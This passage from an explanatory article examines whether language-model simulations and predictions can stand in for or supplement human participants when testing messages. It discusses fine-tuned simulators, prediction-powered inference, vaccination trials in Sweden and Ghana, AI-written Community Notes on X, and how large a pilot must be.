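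The main measure was how far, on average, the simulated answers would have to move for their distribution to match that of the human answers. Every answer scale was first converted to run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the answers | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 |
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 |
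| Random resamples of the human answers | 0.125 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance between Qwen's predicted distribution of answers and people's actual answers by 26%, and made Qwen 13% better than GPT-4o on experiments not used in the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Qwen did no better than a guess that spread the answers evenly across the options.

Its predictions of individual answers got slightly worse, with accuracy falling from 72.9% to 69.5%. Kolluri and colleagues explain that a model can avoid large errors on individuals by always answering near the middle of the scale, although no real population answers that way. GPT-4o's answers had a standard deviation of 0.154, compared with 0.192 for people and 0.195 for the fine-tuned Llama model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to correct the narrow spread that can inflate standardised effects.

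None of these figures measures a treatment effect. Kolluri and colleagues argue for matching distributions because every statistical test of an experiment depends on them. But if a message raises ratings by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, that is only 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fine-tuned model's average distance was more than four times as large. Reducing that distance does not necessarily improve the estimated effect, as Li and Ji found with climate messages.

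The paper's largest gain needs the same caution. When the researchers trained a Llama model on some conditions of an experiment and tested it on the others, the distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. They suggest that models can predict how a change of condition affects answers but misjudge the starting point. The distance could also fall if the model simply repeated answers from the conditions it was trained on. Suppose a message moves everyone's answer up by 0.02. A model trained on the control group could repeat that group's answers for the message group and be off by only 0.02, well below 0.063, even though it would be predicting that the message has no effect.

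### Adding a human sample for each message

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that does not require the model to be right. Researchers measure the outcome in a small random sample of people and have the model predict it both for them and for a much larger group whom nobody has tested. For an average, the estimate is

estimate = average prediction for the untested people + average of (measured − predicted) for the tested people

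The first part is precise because the group is large, but it includes any bias in the model. The second part measures that bias and removes it.

To measure a treatment effect, researchers calculate this estimate separately for people who received the message and people who did not, then subtract the second result from the first. In the invented example below, an agency asks people how likely they are to get vaccinated, from 0 to 100. It surveys 200 people who received the message and 200 who did not, and has a model predict the answers of another 5,000 people in each group.

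| | With message | Without message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, untested people | 68 | 60 | 8 |
| Average prediction, tested people | 67 | 61 | 6 |
| Average measured answer, tested people | 54 | 51 | 3 |
| Correction (measured − predicted) | −13 | −10 | −3 |
| Corrected estimate | 55 | 50 | 5 |

The model alone would give an effect of 8 points and the human sample alone would give 3. The corrected estimate is 5. The model predicted a difference of 6 points between the two tested groups but 8 points between the larger groups, which suggests that chance had put slightly less willing people in the tested group that got the message. The method corrects for this by adding the 2-point gap between the predictions to the human result.

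If the model had rated everyone who saw the message 20 points higher, its first two averages in that column would be 88 and 87. The correction would then be −33, and the estimate would still be 55. Any constant error cancels in this way. Errors that vary from person to person cancel only on average, so a single estimate can be wrong. If the experiment were repeated many times, the estimates would centre on the true effect.

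The correction works only if the tested people are a random sample of the same population as the untested ones. If the agency tests only volunteers who like surveys, the correction measures the model's error for volunteers and may not apply to anyone else. The agency must also use the same model and prompt for both groups, and the model must not have learned from the tested people's answers.

#### What poor predictions cost

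Bad predictions make the estimate less precise. The correction is an average of prediction errors, and the more those errors vary between people, the more the average depends on who is in the sample. If the errors vary more than the answers do, the agency would get a better estimate by ignoring the model.

Researchers can avoid this by multiplying every prediction by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, before applying the formula. A weight of 0 leaves only the human data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the predictions are biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as the human data alone.

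The table below continues the example, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points for people's answers and 20 points for the predictions. With human data alone, the standard error of the effect is 2.5 points.

| Correlation between predictions and answers | Standard error at full weight | Standard error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 0.4 | 2.53 | 2.30 |
| 0 | 3.23 | 2.50 |

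If the predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with individual people's answers, giving them the best weight improves precision about as much as recruiting 18% more people would. Generating more predictions hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would only match recruiting 19% more people. Halving the number of participants without losing precision would require a correlation of about 0.7. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 was with the average effects of many experiments, not with individual answers.

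The best weight for the correction can be quite low. When Zhu and colleagues combined GPT-4o's simulated answers to foreign-policy questions with small human samples, they estimated weights of about 0.11 to 0.12. Applying the correction at full weight gave the largest error of the calibrated methods they compared.

#### Designs that mix people and predictions

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, develop this approach for randomised experiments. They treat predictions as additional measurements and not as replacements for people, and derive several estimators that remain unbiased in samples of limited size. One allows a different weight in each condition, in case the model predicts one group better than the other. Another has the model predict each person's answer both with and without the message. Someone who scores high in one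 prediction usually scores high in the other, so the difference between the two varies less than it would if they were unrelated.

The software guide *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026) applies the estimators to invented data with a true effect of 0.3. The data include 200 tested people and predictions for 1,000 others.

| Method | Estimated effect | Standard error |
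|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 0.498 | 0.133 |
| One prediction per person, full weight | 0.331 | 0.107 |
| Two predictions per person, separate weights | 0.177 | 0.096 |

The last method is the most precise, but here its estimate was further from 0.3 than the second method's, and its 95% interval included zero. A smaller standard error makes large errors less likely, but it doesn't make every estimate more accurate.

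The guide also shows how to divide a budget. If a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent, $5,000 buys either 1,000 people or 970 people plus predictions for another 7,500. The second design spends only 3% of the money on the model, but it reduces the expected standard error from 0.060 to 0.043, about what 1,900 people would achieve without predictions. However, van Loon and Kanopka generated their invented predictions from the answers themselves, so the two had a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. A language model's predictions may be much less informative.

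### Two vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested both fine-tuning and prediction-powered inference on two completed field experiments that promoted COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers had designed the interventions, and the experiments measured vaccination through official records rather than survey answers.

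The Swedish trial randomly assigned 8,286 adults to a control group or one of five treatments. One was a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated, three were nudges, and one left out reminders. The Ghanaian trial covered 3,075 people in 234 villages and randomised by village. Each person watched a 45-second video containing a health message, an offer of about $3, an offer of about $10, or unrelated material.

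Batistoni and colleagues gave each model a participant's profile and treatment, and recorded the probability it assigned to that person getting vaccinated. They compared four ways of preparing the models:

- using the model as released
- fine-tuning it on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys, with 87,680 records in all
- fine-tuning it on a pilot, a random 20% of the trial itself
- fine-tuning it on the other studies and then on the pilot

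The researchers tested four open models from two families, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, in all four setups, and tested GPT-4o only as released. They used a further 20% of each trial as the human sample for prediction-powered inference and compared the predictions with the remaining 60%.

The table shows the predicted effect of the Swedish payment, which actually raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in that remaining group. The last column shows the typical error (root mean square) across all five Swedish treatments.

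| Fine-tuning | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 2.3–24.7 |
| Other studies | 8.1 | 45.1 | 20.0 | −5.0 | 8.0–19.1 |
| Pilot | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.3–3.0 |
| Other studies, then pilot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.3–3.3 |

After training on the other studies, the models predicted that the same payment would have effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Multiplying all four predictions by the same number could not correct them, because three are too high by very different factors and the fourth has the wrong sign. Predicting no effect for all five treatments would have given a typical error of 2.3 points, far below that of any of these models.

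Part of the problem was the training data, which included only two cash incentives with a measured effect on behaviour. One had raised vaccination by 1 point. A labelling mistake, which the researchers found after the runs, made the other appear to have lowered it by 14 points. Training on more data with fewer errors might work better. But the models' predictions also varied far too much with the wording of the treatment. Wording accounted for 61% to 72% of the variation in three models' predictions, compared with 0.2% of the variation in what people did.

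#### Copying the pilot

Fine-tuning on the pilot looks much more successful, but it did about as well as using the pilot's own vaccination rates as predictions, without any model. In both trials, more than 80% of the rates predicted after fine-tuning were as close to the real ones as sampling error allows.

The predicted effects also followed the pilot's results, including their errors. In Sweden, the simple difference between the payment and control groups was 1.6 points in the pilot, and the models trained on it predicted 1.6 to 2.8 points. The models' typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, no smaller than the error from predicting no effect. The pilot's estimates had a smaller typical error of 1.7 points.

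The Ghanaian pilot was a worse guide because it had only ten or eleven villages per treatment. By chance, the larger cash offer appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot, but it raised vaccination by 11.2 points in the villages kept for testing. Because the prompts named the villages, the models mostly learned which pilot villages had high vaccination rates. The names explained 96% to 99% of the variation in the models' predictions for the pilot villages, but they were no help in predicting vaccination elsewhere. The smaller cash offer raised vaccination by 22.4 points in the pilot and 13.3 points in the test villages, but the models predicted an increase of only 1.8 to 6.6 points in the test villages.

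Measured effects in trials of this size are noisy too. Even someone who knew the true effects could have had a typical error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. The results therefore can't prove that the models trained on the pilot learned nothing about the treatments, but they give no sign that the models had any information about the effects beyond what was in the pilot data.

GPT-4o put the payment effect at 4.2 points, the same as the published figure, and Qwen3 32B came close to all three Ghanaian effects after training on the other studies. These predictions are impressive, but both models are newer than the publications, so their original training data may have included the results. Including a study in the training data does not guarantee accurate predictions, though. OLMo 2's training data includes the Swedish study, and OLMo 2 did not reproduce its findings.

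#### Small gains in precision

Batistoni and colleagues then used the predictions in a form of prediction-powered inference. In Sweden, this improved precision by up to 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 people to the human sample of 1,657. GPT-4o's predictions improved precision by 6% to 11%, even though its predicted vaccination rates were off by 10 to 16 percentage points. Its predictions still partly distinguished people who were more likely to get vaccinated from those who were less likely, and the correction removed the error in the overall rate.

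A conventional statistical model did nearly as well as the language models. The Swedish questionnaire had four questions about attitudes to vaccination, and a logistic regression on those answers gained 9% to 15%.

Asking a model directly for a probability is more useful here than having it simulate participants who only give an answer. When researchers replaced each probability with a simulated yes or no, the average gain for models trained on the pilot fell from 10% to 2%. The simulated answers lose information, because a person with a 60% chance of getting vaccinated and one with a 90% chance will often both come out as "yes".

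In Ghana, no gain was distinguishable from zero. Vaccination depended heavily on the village, and the profiles did not indicate which villages would have high rates. Testing the same number of people across all the villages, instead of everyone in 45 of them, would have helped much more, reducing the standard error by 31% to 41%.

A gain of 15% means a trial could reach the same precision with 13% fewer people. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) reports reductions in sample size of up to 20% in other experiments. Batistoni and colleagues looked at only two trials and didn't test any of the strongest current models. They expect larger gains from interviews and open-ended answers, which a language model can process but an ordinary regression can't.

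### Letting people decide which corrections to show

Some systems ask people to rate each text before showing it widely, rather than relying on the model's estimate. On the social network X, volunteers write and rate *Community Notes*, short texts that add context to misleading posts. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, while people still do all the rating. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025.

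Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They run it at SpaceXAI, the company behind X's Grok models. In June 2026 the writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that people rated helpful enough to show.

The writer estimates its own success. Two Grok models draft notes, and another Grok model, which the company trained on past ratings, predicts whether each draft will earn Helpful status. This model and other filters reject most drafts. The writer submitted a note for 12% to 30% of the posts for which it had a draft, depending on how strongly users had signalled that a post needed one. Even after this selection, only 8% to 10.5% of those posts got a note from the writer that people rated helpful enough to show.

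Many of the others were still undecided. A note needs about ten ratings to succeed, and more than half of the undecided notes on the platform had fewer. The rate for human writers was also about 10%, though Miller and colleagues counted only notes with enough ratings to judge. But the figures show why a model's approval could not replace the raters, even when the model has learned from their past decisions.

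The prediction then improves as ratings arrive. A second model checks each note's ratings every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This is one reason the writer produced 52% of the successful notes while using 22% of the raters' work.

The rules also make overestimation costly. X sets each AI writer's daily limit by its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

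A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can submit 500. If a writer overestimates its notes and submits too many weak ones, its hit rate will fall and it will be allowed fewer notes.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested another AI writer on X and found that 13.1% of its notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human notes. The AI writer's rate was still higher than that of 84.7% of individual human writers. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the AI writer, which tended to submit its notes later and so collected fewer ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how X has also involved people in the writing. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some notes and revised them in response to people's ratings and suggestions.

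However, helpfulness ratings measure what raters think of a note, not its effect on readers. Ratings of draft health messages have a similar limitation and can favour a message that changes fewer minds. Miller and colleagues cite separate evidence that notes change behaviour, including a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but they don't compare the effects of AI and human notes on readers. To measure these effects, X would have to withhold some successful notes at random and compare what people believe or share with and without them.

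### When is a small pilot enough?

Many organisations without thousands of volunteer raters could still test a message on a few hundred people, which is enough to expose a prediction that is far too high. In the headline study, 176 readers were enough to rule out the gain in trust that o3-mini's simulation implied for milder words. The Swedish pilot had 1,657 people in six groups. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between any two was uncertain by at most about 8 points either way. That would have been precise enough to reject predictions of 45 and 20 points for the payment, but not to distinguish the measured effect of 4.7 points from zero.

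In the invented flu example, message C raises bookings from 20% to 23% and message D raises them to 24%, while the model predicts that D will add 12 percentage points. The table shows how quickly the number of people needed in each group grows, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

| What the agency wants to know | People per group |
|---|---|
| Is the effect of D smaller than the predicted 12 points? | about 420 |
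| Does D have any effect? | about 1,700 |
| Is D better than C? | about 28,000 |

These numbers are for a pilot in which the agency randomises individuals. If it randomises whole villages or clinics, a pilot with hundreds of people in ten places may show little more than how those places differ, as in Ghana.

Model predictions would reduce the 28,000 only slightly, to about 24,500 with a 15% gain in precision, the largest in the Swedish trial. Whether the comparison is worth making depends on how many people will get the message. If the mailing goes to 5,000 people, choosing C over D loses 50 bookings, and the agency can pick one without a trial. The loss grows to 50,000 bookings in a mailing to five million, where the agency has enough recipients to run the trial on the first batch of letters.
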